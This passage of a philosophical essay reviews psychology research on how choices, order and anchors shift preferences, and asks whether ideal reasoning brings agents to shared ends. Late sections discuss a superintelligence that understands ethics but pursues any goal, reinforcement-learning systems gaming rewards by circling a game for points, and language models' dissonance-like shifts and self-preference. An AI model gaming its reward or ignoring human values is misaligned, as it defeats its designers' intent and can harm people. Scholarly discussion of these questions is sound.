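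In a second experiment, the researchers left out the locations and told another 80 students to put off deciding, because a larger company might buy one of the chains. Students leaning towards Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings, but those leaning towards Splendor had not clearly done so. A coherence shift can therefore begin before a person commits to anything, so it is more than an excuse made up afterwards. Thagard and Verbeurgt's model roughly predicts this, because in it a decision and the considerations behind it support each other.

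The result is a mild form of path dependence. Two groups with similar values came to weigh commutes and offices differently because of where a shop happened to be, but Simon and colleagues found no reversals of preference. Their materials made reversals unlikely, because hardly anyone could come to prefer a lower salary. The researchers had seen larger shifts in earlier experiments on legal cases, where the arguments were more abstract and either of two precedents could reasonably seem better. Sacred values resemble the legal arguments more than the salaries. Whether renting out a holy site dishonours it is open to interpretation, so a person's leaning might have more influence on her conclusion.

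### Shifts that fade

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues had 28 students choose between the same two chains, again without the difference in location. When the students rated the features a week later, their ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to their original levels. Another 82 students made two choices between jobs and gave their final ratings within about 15 minutes. By then, the ratings had already returned to their original levels in three of the four groups. The researchers had no clear explanation for the fourth group, the students who chose Bonnie's Best, but suggested that sacrificing comfort for a higher salary might have made them more self-conscious.

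*The Elasticity of Preferences*, a 2016 paper that Dan Simon co-wrote, reports that when people repeated such a task six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned almost to their original levels. Their preferences then shifted again to support the new choice, whichever option that was. This counts against the view that small accidents lead people to lastingly different preferences, since the first choice should then have clearly influenced the second.

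Simon and colleagues suggest an explanation based on neural networks. During a decision, some considerations become more active and others less so, but the connections between them change slowly and stay much the same. Once the decision is over, the activity dies down. They add that the shifts may last longer when people meet something unfamiliar or keep returning to a decision they regret. Their participants had nothing at stake and could forget the imaginary jobs as soon as they left the room, whereas the Lakota have been arguing about the Black Hills award for more than forty years.

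A temporary shift can also have permanent consequences. A council might sell a site while its members briefly find the buyer's offer more attractive than usual. Who owns the land would then depend on an accident of timing, even though no member's ends had changed. Simon and colleagues point out that this may cause some of the regret people feel after a big decision.

Keith Holyoak, who worked on the job studies, and Derek Powell extended the idea to ethics in *Deontological Coherence* (2016). On their account, people reach a moral judgement by fitting together duties, rights, beliefs about the facts and feelings about those involved, and an emerging verdict can change how they see all of these. This would help explain why Liu and Ditto's moral essays changed people's minds about whether executions deter murder. Because the account covers duties and rights, it comes closer to sacred values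 than the job studies do. But Holyoak and Powell built this framework from a review of other research, and they do not estimate how long a person's sense of duty stays changed once the case is settled.

### Choosing first and liking afterwards

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and rate them all again. Their ratings rose for the appliance they chose and fell for the one they rejected. Psychologists have repeated the experiment many times with other goods, and call the result the spreading of alternatives. According to Lee and Holyoak (2023), psychologists have commonly seen it as a way of reducing dissonance. On this view, a woman who has turned down a good toaster feels better if she decides it was not so good.

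The finding would matter a great deal to the argument about arbitrary ends. Someone who is almost indifferent between two things might as well toss a coin. If choosing one made her value it more, and this happened even with the things people care about most, a coin toss could give her a new end.

But Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that Brehm's method can produce spreading when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose people like each poster at either 6 or 8, and the two are equally common. Each rating comes out one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances, so a poster someone likes at 6 gets a 5 or a 7, and one she likes at 8 gets a 7 or a 9.

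Suppose 100 people each rate two posters 7. A person may still like one poster more than the other, because a true liking of either 6 or 8 can produce a rating of 7. Each person chooses the poster they truly like better, or picks at random if they like both equally, and then rates both again.

| True liking of the two posters | People | Average second rating, chosen poster | Average second rating, rejected poster |
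|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Both 8 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| One 6, one 8 | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone | 100 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The ratings of the chosen posters have risen from 7 to 7.5 and those of the rejected ones have fallen from 7 to 6.5, although everyone likes every poster exactly as much as before. The mistake is that researchers sort the posters by what people picked, so the posters people had liked better all along mostly end up in the "chosen" pile.

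The same problem affects an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, which Chen and Risen discuss. The researchers found three treats that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, offered two of them, and then offered the rejected treat against the third. Children took the rejected treat only 37 percent of the time, but that is close to what we should expect even if rejecting a treat doesn't put them off it. Suppose a child picks an apple over a banana, and the third treat is a cherry. Only three rankings fit her choice: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of the three, so she should take the banana about a third of the time.

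### A proof with a gap and an effect that survived

Chen and Risen also offer a general proof. They assume that ratings and choices both reflect people's preferences to some extent, and that ratings do so imperfectly. They conclude that Brehm's method will always show spreading, on average, even when people's preferences are perfectly stable.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) shows that the proof is wrong because it assumes that if someone rates one item two points above another, the expected gap in her second ratings is also two points. Part of a large gap usually comes from chance, though, and is unlikely to recur. In the example above, suppose someone gives one poster a 9 and another a 5. Her true likings must be 8 and 6, so she chooses the first. Her second ratings will average 8 and 6, so the gap will shrink from 4 to 2, and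 the method would show *negative* spreading.

The correction only partly rescues the method. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the false effect appears whenever the first ratings are equal, provided that equal ratings do not guarantee equal liking. Experimenters usually pick items with close ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that psychologists should stop using the method, but they argue that decades of positive results are still some evidence, because the method's bias does not always favor a positive result.

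Chen and Risen tested their criticism on 80 people at the University of Chicago, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the ones they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, as in Brehm's method, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected it, but their prints still moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. In a second study, with 100 people who expected to take the chosen print home, the averages were 1.94 places for those who chose between rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterward. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that choosing may have affected people's preferences.

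Other researchers have separated the effect of choosing from the information that a choice reveals. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues. Participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too quickly to read, but they actually saw strings of nonsense letters for two milliseconds. They still came to rate a destination more highly if they thought they had chosen it, but not if a computer had made the choice. Their tastes cannot have guided a choice between nonsense strings, so the choice was close to random, yet it changed what they liked.

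Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that avoided the flaw and found a small effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier estimate, from studies that had the flaw, was 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 studies without the flaw, covering 2,191 people. It estimated the effect at 0.40 and found no evidence that journals had published only the successes. The effect therefore seems real, and it is about two thirds as large as psychologists had thought.

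It is much harder to say how long the effect lasts. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* notes that researchers have reported durations from a few minutes to several years. The longest claim comes from Sharot and colleagues, who tested people again after three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt this claim because the comparison relied on choices made three years after the first session, when people may have been more careful or less careful than before. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference for that comparison in the later session.

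In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) looked for the effect with real money. They offered people a lottery alongside either an obviously worse one or an obviously better one, at random, to control whether people chose or rejected it. Participants then chose between the same lottery and a new one. Over eight such pairs, people who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The 586 people in this analysis had all chosen the obviously better lottery every time.

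This is good evidence that merely choosing something does not make people want it more when they know exactly what it is worth. It is weaker evidence about coherence pressure, because the participants chose between a lottery and a plainly worse one and so had no conflict to resolve. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that they did not test choices that involve giving something up.

None of these experiments concerned sacred values, and the effect may not carry over to them. It is supposed to be strongest after a difficult choice between similarly attractive options, but the students in Zurich found it slightly easier to choose between something sacred and something useful than to make a routine choice. The effect is more likely to appear in tragic trade-offs, where both options are sacred. A tribe that could recover only one of two holy sites might later come to feel that the lost one had been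 less holy. That would be a change in how much people value something for its own sake, but nobody seems to have studied it.

### Arguing against one's own view

In another classic method, researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion. They lead some writers to feel they can refuse, and instruct the others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that people who felt free to refuse will change their opinion more, because they cannot tell themselves that they had no choice.

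*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and van Leeuwen, 2024) reports a test of this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Contrary to the central prediction, people who had felt free to refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who had not. The result held when Vaidis and colleagues varied which participants they excluded and how they measured attitudes.

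But people who wrote against their own view did move towards the essay's position more than people who wrote about something neutral. A critic of the replication could say that the instructions gave nobody much sense of control, so the test of choice was too weak. A simpler explanation for the shift is that people who think up arguments for a position may find some of them convincing. The writers' final opinions would then depend on their route because the experimenter had decided which side's arguments they would think about. The obvious remedy is to have them write an essay for the other side too. The topic was university policy, which few people hold sacred, and the researchers measured opinions in the same session.

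### Defending answers they never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a magic trick to study opinions closer to sacred values. They gave 160 people in Sweden a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. Some statements were general, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others concerned current disputes, such as government surveillance of email. As people turned the pages, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning underneath. The participants' marks didn't move, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to read email now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be allowed to.

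The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. They had reversed two statements for each person, and 69 percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the reversals. About half argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of their original answer.

This is probably the most troubling result in the literature for anyone who trusts their own moral explanations, but its implications for values are less clear. A person may answer a question about surveillance without caring much about it, and some participants may have noticed a problem but been too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues also did not select positions that participants refused to trade. It is hard to imagine a Lakota elder reading that the Black Hills should be sold and defending that as her own view.

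Strandberg and others later tested whether such changes last, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their attitudes were still closer to the false answers they had accepted, especially if they had given arguments for them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 new people and got the same result. Johansson and others (2013) had already used switched choices to show that people's later preferences can follow a choice they never made, and offered this as an answer to Chen and Risen. Because the researchers decide which option people will think they chose, people's existing tastes cannot explain the result.

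A week is much longer than 15 minutes, and the political study is the best evidence here that an accident can move an opinion about something important. But the participants were mistaken about what they had said, and it is sensible for people to give some weight to their past opinions, since they may have had good reasons for them. If the researchers had explained the trick and some people had then kept their new opinions, the case for path dependence would be stronger. Even then, an opinion about a policy is often a belief about means. A person can change her mind about surveillance while still wanting safety and privacy just as much.

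### Philosophers and the order of cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran the cleanest test of order effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They showed professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair was two trolley problems. In the first, saving five people means switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the second it means pushing someone in front of the trolley.

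The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. People who considered pushing first tended to judge the two acts more alike, because they carried some of their disapproval over to the switch. Those who began with the switch could approve of it and still condemn pushing. The philosophers then said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect. Although they had all read the same cases by then, the order substantially influenced which principles they endorsed.

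Pressure to be coherent seems to have let an accident influence which principle the philosophers accepted. A philosopher who has just treated the two acts differently needs a doctrine that explains why, and one who has just treated them alike has less need for it. Both sets of answers are consistent. The one-at-a-time procedure that Thagard and Verbeurgt warned against would behave in much the same way.

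In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether careful thought would help. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand, were no less affected than the rest.

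These experiments meet more of the conditions than any others. Participants received the same information in different orders, and they were unusually good at this sort of reasoning. But the researchers measured everyone in a single sitting, and a philosopher who endorsed double effect then may well have returned to her usual view by the next day. The dilemmas did involve human life, which most people hold sacred. But nobody came to care less about the person on the track, and the order changed only people's judgement about how to apply that concern.

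### Orderly prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, so that 34 became $34. The students said whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for each. Students with the highest two-digit numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16.

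The students' prices were nevertheless sensible relative to each other. Nearly all of them offered more for a rare wine than for an average one, and more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. In other experiments, Ariely and colleagues paid people to listen to unpleasant noises. The first sum people considered affected how much they asked for, but whatever that sum was, they asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The first sum still had an effect after people had considered others. Some people considered a low price, then a middling one, then a high one, while others considered the same prices in reverse order. At the end, those who had started with the high price were still asking for more.

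This is a good model of arbitrary but coherent values. Someone who saw only one student's prices could not tell that they depended on a social security number. The prices would pass Guzmán and colleagues' test of consistency, which checks only whether a person's choices fit together. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) observe in *Preference Change Through Choice* that the influence of the starting numbers can persist through a longer series of decisions.

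However, other economists have had trouble getting such large effects. As reasons for caution, Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite two papers, from 2012 and 2014, that found weaker effects or none. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), Lunzheng Li, Zacharias Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides combined 24 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments.

The prices are also very different from sacred values. A student who offers $56 for a keyboard has not come to want keyboards for their own sake, and the method only works if people are willing to name a figure. The settlers and refugees who grew angrier when researchers added money to a peace deal would presumably have refused to name one. Arbitrary numbers might have more effect on people like Daniel, who cares about the holy site but is prepared to weigh it against clinics. If the first offer he hears is for one clinic,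 he may later think that two is generous. He would still have the same end, but the first offer he happened to hear would have affected how much weight he gives it.

### How far this reaches sacred values

Some of these effects are real. People adjust their preferences to fit their choices, and the best-controlled studies still find the effect. The order in which experts consider some familiar cases also affects which principles they later accept. But the evidence is weaker for values closer to final ends. The job ratings shifted only temporarily, the philosophers changed their judgements about cases and principles, and the week-long changes were in political opinions that people had reached through a false belief.

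Rokeach's students still ranked equality higher more than a year after their session, which makes them the best example of a lasting change in something like a final end. But the session gave them information that the control group did not get, so the new ranking is hard to treat as an accident.

Sacred values may be more stable than opinions about cubicles, because people have usually held them for years, their communities keep reminding them of these values, and many refuse to begin the kind of comparison that could produce a coherence shift. But sacred values are often vague about what they require, and vague considerations shifted the most in the legal experiments. A person could hold the Black Hills sacred all her life, and her view of what that forbids could still depend on the order in which she first heard the arguments.

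An experiment could test this fairly directly. Researchers could recruit people who hold a place sacred and have not yet formed a view about accepting rent for it. Half would discuss the history of its seizure before the benefits of the money, and the other half would discuss the benefits first. A month later, each group would repeat the discussion in the opposite order. If the groups still disagreed after a year about what they wanted for the place itself, and not just about whether to accept the rent, the route would have decided something that matters to this argument. Until someone finds such a difference, path dependence in sacred values is a reasonable suspicion without direct evidence.

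## What human evidence can show about ideal agents

Suppose researchers ran the experiment on rent for a holy place, and the two groups still disagreed after a year. A defender of convergence could accept the result but deny that it counts against her view. The participants spent only a few evenings on a question that deserves years. They forgot much of what they heard, were not always honest with themselves about why they leaned one way, and knew that their neighbours would ask what they had decided. People in that position often reframe a conflict instead of thinking it through, so their behaviour may reveal very little about an agent without those limits.

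Some of the findings support her. The communal justification for sending Masses to India had a larger advantage among students who were trying to remember a hard number, and the shifts in job ratings mostly faded within minutes. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji describes a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous but, instead of quitting, looks for flaws in the evidence or thinks of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes. Someone who knew all the facts and weighed them properly could take little comfort from the grandmother's example.

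Other findings are less helpful to the defender of convergence. Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs matched especially closely among people who considered themselves well informed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were as prone to order effects as anyone else, even when encouraged to reflect. Skill at reasoning can also make people better at finding reasons for what they already want to think. The defender can rightly answer that a few minutes of reflection is nothing like ideal deliberation, but then she has to say what ideal deliberation is like.

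### Describing the ideal without its conclusions

Someone who argues that coherence leads agents to shared ends can define idealization by improvements that anyone could recognize without knowing which ends they lead to, such as more time, a perfect memory, true beliefs about the facts and a complete search of the alternatives. She can't define it as whatever process leads everyone to the same ends, since that would build the result into the procedure, as Sobel warned. If she says that an ideal agent "sees what is worth wanting", she has to stop claiming that coherence produces the agreement.

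Sobel distinguishes two senses of "rational." A person who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds has used her information sensibly, even if there is no fire. But she was not fully rational in Smith's sense, which would require her to know that there was no fire. Psychologists can mostly test only whether people use their information sensibly, while convergence is a claim about agents who have all the relevant information.

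Candour is harder to specify, but the defender could probably do it by requiring an agent to give an argument the same weight whichever side it helps. If a man accepts a survey as proof that a holy site matters to local people, he should also accept an equally good survey that found the opposite. This requirement doesn't specify what he should want for the site.

The order in which an agent takes up considerations causes more trouble. An ideal agent could presumably go through them in every possible order (3,628,800 orders for ten considerations). Suppose half of these orders left it wanting to keep the site closed to visitors, for the site's own sake, and the other half left it wanting to share the site. The agent would know that its ends depended on the order, but coherence would give it no way to choose between them. Perhaps some further argument would decide the matter, but the defender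 needs a reason to expect that.

Some combinations of experience may also be impossible for a single agent to fully take in. To judge what a sacred place is worth, an agent might need to know both what it is like never to have doubted the place's holiness and what it is like to have lost that faith. Having one experience may prevent the agent from properly having the other. Sobel says that he and several other philosophers have found serious conceptual problems in the idea of ideal deliberation, though he sets them aside when he criticizes Smith.

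### What better reasoning would remove

If the defender keeps to improvements of this kind, only some of the effects from the experiments and from Thagard and Verbeurgt's model would disappear.

| Effect | Would it survive better reasoning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A council stays at a coherence score of 10 when it could reach 11 | No | With enough power, it could compare every arrangement |
| People adjust their factual beliefs to fit a moral verdict | No | An ideal agent has no false beliefs |
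| People defend survey answers they never gave | No | An ideal agent remembers its answers |
| A job's features look better to someone leaning towards it | Probably not | The shift usually fades, and the agent could allow for it |
| The first price people consider affects later ones | Unclear | Finding the cause does not supply a better price |
| People refuse to compare a sacred value with money | Unclear | Refusing may be part of the commitment |
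| Two arrangements are equally coherent | Yes | There is no better arrangement to find |
| Consistent people give the same lives different weights | Yes, unless they disagree about facts | Each set of choices is already in order |

Prices can be hard to correct, even after someone learns what biased them. A student who learns that her social security number led her to offer $56 for a keyboard has good reason to distrust that figure, and she can settle on another by thinking about how much she types. Daniel, who weighs the holy site against clinics, might learn that the first offer he heard made two clinics seem generous. He would then have to decide again how many clinics would be enough, and the discovery wouldn't help him do so.

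The most serious problem for the defender is that participants in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemma disagreed about how to weigh civilians' lives against soldiers'. Some always spared every civilian, and others always saved every soldier. Greater reasoning power would help both groups apply their rules more exactly. The groups did not disagree about how many people would die, because the researchers had stipulated the numbers. They might still move closer together if they knew more about what it is like to be a conscript or to live through a bombing. If that did not help, it is hard to see what else the defender could offer them without assuming a view about whose lives should count for more.

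### Answering to an audience

Poor memory and lack of time limit a person thinking alone, but Tetlock has also studied the influence of other people. He describes people not only as amateur theologians but also as amateur politicians, who have to justify themselves to those whose approval they need. In his research on accountability, people who knew their audience's views tended to shift their stated opinions towards those views. When they did not know the audience's views and had not yet committed themselves, they thought in a more balanced way and anticipated objections. Once they had taken a position, they put more effort into defending it.

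This helps identify which responses to taboo trade-offs are social. An official who blurs a trade-off or passes it to someone else is probably concerned with how others will react, and would have less reason to do so if nobody could find out. Outrage at Robert, the hospital manager who hesitated over a child's transplant, may also be partly a way to show others what one values. The people who turned down money to write "I don't believe in God" and then burn the paper had no human audience, though a believer might think that God was watching. Coherence shifts in the job experiments look private too, since the students had little reason to care what anyone thought of their views on cubicles.

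Removing the audience would not necessarily bring people together. A tribal councillor and a senator answer to different voters, who probably keep each of them close to their own side. Without that pressure the two might find more common ground, but the members of each side might also drift apart from one another. Answering to others can also improve reasoning, as it did for the people who did not know their audience's views. For a contractualist like Scanlon, as Smith describes him, a large part of morality is whether one can justify one's conduct to others, so an ideal agent would still have to ask whether it could.

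### Why the evidence is lopsided

Smith wanted convergence to be necessary in 1994, meaning that every possible agent would converge under ideal conditions. Disagreement among ordinary people does not refute this claim, because they do not meet those conditions. Their agreement gives it little support either, since they all belong to one species and often share a culture.

Either result should change confidence in convergence only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Anna thinks convergence is as likely to be true as false. She thinks hurried people have an 80 percent chance of disagreeing about a holy site if convergence is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false. If they disagree, her confidence in convergence should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. She also thinks people from one culture have a 90 percent chance of agreeing after a long discussion if convergence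 is true and an 80 percent chance if it is false. If they agree, her confidence should rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

Agreement between people who started with radically different values and changed their minds because of good arguments would be much better evidence of convergence. If Anna thinks the chance of such agreement is 60 percent if convergence is true and 10 percent if it is false, seeing it should raise her confidence in convergence from 50 to 86 percent. But the 10 percent has to include the chance that human biology caused the agreement, and she may have set it too low.

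Dung discusses an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. Their intelligence may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazi ideology. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and needed no unusual insight to see that the regime was their enemy. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis.

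### A machine that understands ethics and ignores it

Dung uses the example to introduce a view he rejects, that a superintelligence would be moral because it was intelligent. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too. Peter Railton, drawing partly on research on psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If so, a machine could not easily become very intelligent without acquiring some moral abilities.

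Dung replies that being able to do something does not give an agent a motive to do it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and not care about their conclusions. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but have no reason to change them. He compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. If that goal changed, he might join the opposing team, so the change would be a mistake by the standard of his current goal.

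But people do seem to change their final ends, and Dung offers two replies to this objection. One is that people don't revise their final ends either, because these are really biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen. This seems wrong, because hunger strikers have starved to death for causes they held sacred. Dung's better reply is that machines may differ from people, because the process that gives a machine its goals may be separate from its reasoning, whereas in people the two may be connected. If he is right, studies of people are a poor guide to what goals machines will have.

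Olle Häggström gives a different argument that a superintelligence would be moral. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the claim about motivation. But Dung points out that the claim about motivation concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the claim implies only that what it said was not a sincere moral judgement.

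Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a reward and a system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Systems can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, however silly. Some have learned to move in endless circles in a video game because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire all the abilities of a superintelligence no matter which reward it was trained on. His argument is also weaker against the machine Petersen describes, which is still working out its goal and so has no settled goal to protect.

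### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o with a version of an essay-writing experiment that psychologists use on people. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then rated him on four seven-point scales. The rating prompt told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. In 50 of the 150 conversations, it wrote about an unrelated topic instead. When it wrote about Putin, its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

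In half of the 900 conversations in a second study, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful. In the other half, they simply told it to write an essay. Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 4.2 standard deviations with the supposed choice and 3.2 without it. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, though they do not think it is conscious. They accept that a model that has just written praise may tend to write more of it, but argue that this would not explain why offering a choice made the difference in ratings larger.

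Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied it. The ratings followed the essay either way, so Cummins and colleagues see no need to assume that the model was justifying something it had done. This is a good objection to the first study, but they did not vary whether GPT-4o was offered a choice. They observe that language models often respond strongly to arbitrary changes in wording. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al.*, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offer new data against the critics' evidence.

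The effect of choice on GPT-4o may not be very humanlike. When Vaidis and colleagues tested people in 39 laboratories, free choice made no significant difference. GPT-4o's behavior was closer to what psychology textbooks describe, perhaps because it had learned from them.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports a clearer case of a model's behaviour depending on the name of an experiment. gpt-oss-120B saw five scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. It never agreed with them when the prompt described a routine task, but agreed 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch conformity experiment. The same model showed essentially no tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent on it, which is a common human mistake. Something that can reason about a choice therefore need not have every human inconsistency.

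In some settings, a model treats an answer differently when the answer is its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 about the latitudes of cities. The model changed its answer 13 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 33 percent when it was hidden. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. But what a model treats as its own can depend on the prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, under its true identity, GPT-4o favoured itself over Google's Gemini, but it favoured Gemini when the prompt gave it a false identity.

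Some later models also change their answers easily. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25 percent. The researchers had picked safety questions on which the models disagreed, so the figures may be higher than for ordinary questions. These changes depend on the course of the conversation and would not carry over to a new one without the earlier text, so they are far from a lasting change in final ends.

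It is also unclear how much pressure towards coherence these models are under. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a forum post, describes models that were given contradictory identities in their instructions and often preferred to keep them when offered coherent ones. The pattern was weaker in the more capable GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, as a defender of convergence might hope. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), simulated people changed their attitudes in classic experiments if they followed a rule based on a theory such as dissonance, but a simpler simulated person without such a rule did not. Petersen's argument depends on the machine caring about coherence, and designers may have to build that in.

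### A test with two starting points and two routes

The experiment on rent for a holy place had only one kind of participant. A better test of convergence would also include people who regard the place as ordinary land, perhaps from another country. Researchers would randomly assign members of each group to discuss either the history of the seizure or the benefits of the money first, and then the other. Participants would then reflect for two years, with paid time, access to experts, notes of their earlier reasoning and regular practice in arguing for the other side. Half would give their views privately, and the other half would know that their community would read them.

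Before the study starts, philosophers on both sides of the dispute would agree on what counts as better reflection, without mentioning any conclusion about the site. They could require participants to know the main facts, judge evidence for each side by the same standard, and resolve any conflicts among their answers. Researchers would measure participants' final ends by asking about new cases, including some in which protecting the place would bring no other benefit.

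Let *R* be the average difference in final ends between people from the same starting group who took different routes. Let *S* be the average difference between the two starting groups. These are the main possibilities among people who meet the agreed standard:

| Result after two years | What it would support |
|---|---|
| *R* and *S* both fall close to zero | Better reasoning brings people to shared ends |
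| *R* falls close to zero but *S* remains | Ends depend on starting values |
| *R* remains in private and in public | Ends depend on the route |
| *R* remains only in public | The audience keeps people apart |

Language models would allow an even stricter test of *R*. Researchers can start two copies of a model from exactly the same state, which is impossible with people, and vary only the order of the arguments. They would have to give the copies a lasting memory and avoid naming the experiment to them. Models would be less useful for testing *S*, because different models learn from much of the same human writing and might agree for that reason.

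Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, so the trend matters more than the final figures. Researchers could measure *R* and *S* every three months and compare them with how much each person's reasoning had improved. If *S* kept falling as people reasoned better, the defender could reasonably expect it to fall further in agents without human limits. If it levelled off while their reasoning kept improving, she would find it harder to blame the remaining disagreement on those limits. But *S* might also fall because everyone had spent two years with the same experts and picked up their outlook. To check this, researchers could assign some participants to experts from the Lakota tradition and the rest to experts from elsewhere, and see whether both groups moved towards the same ends.
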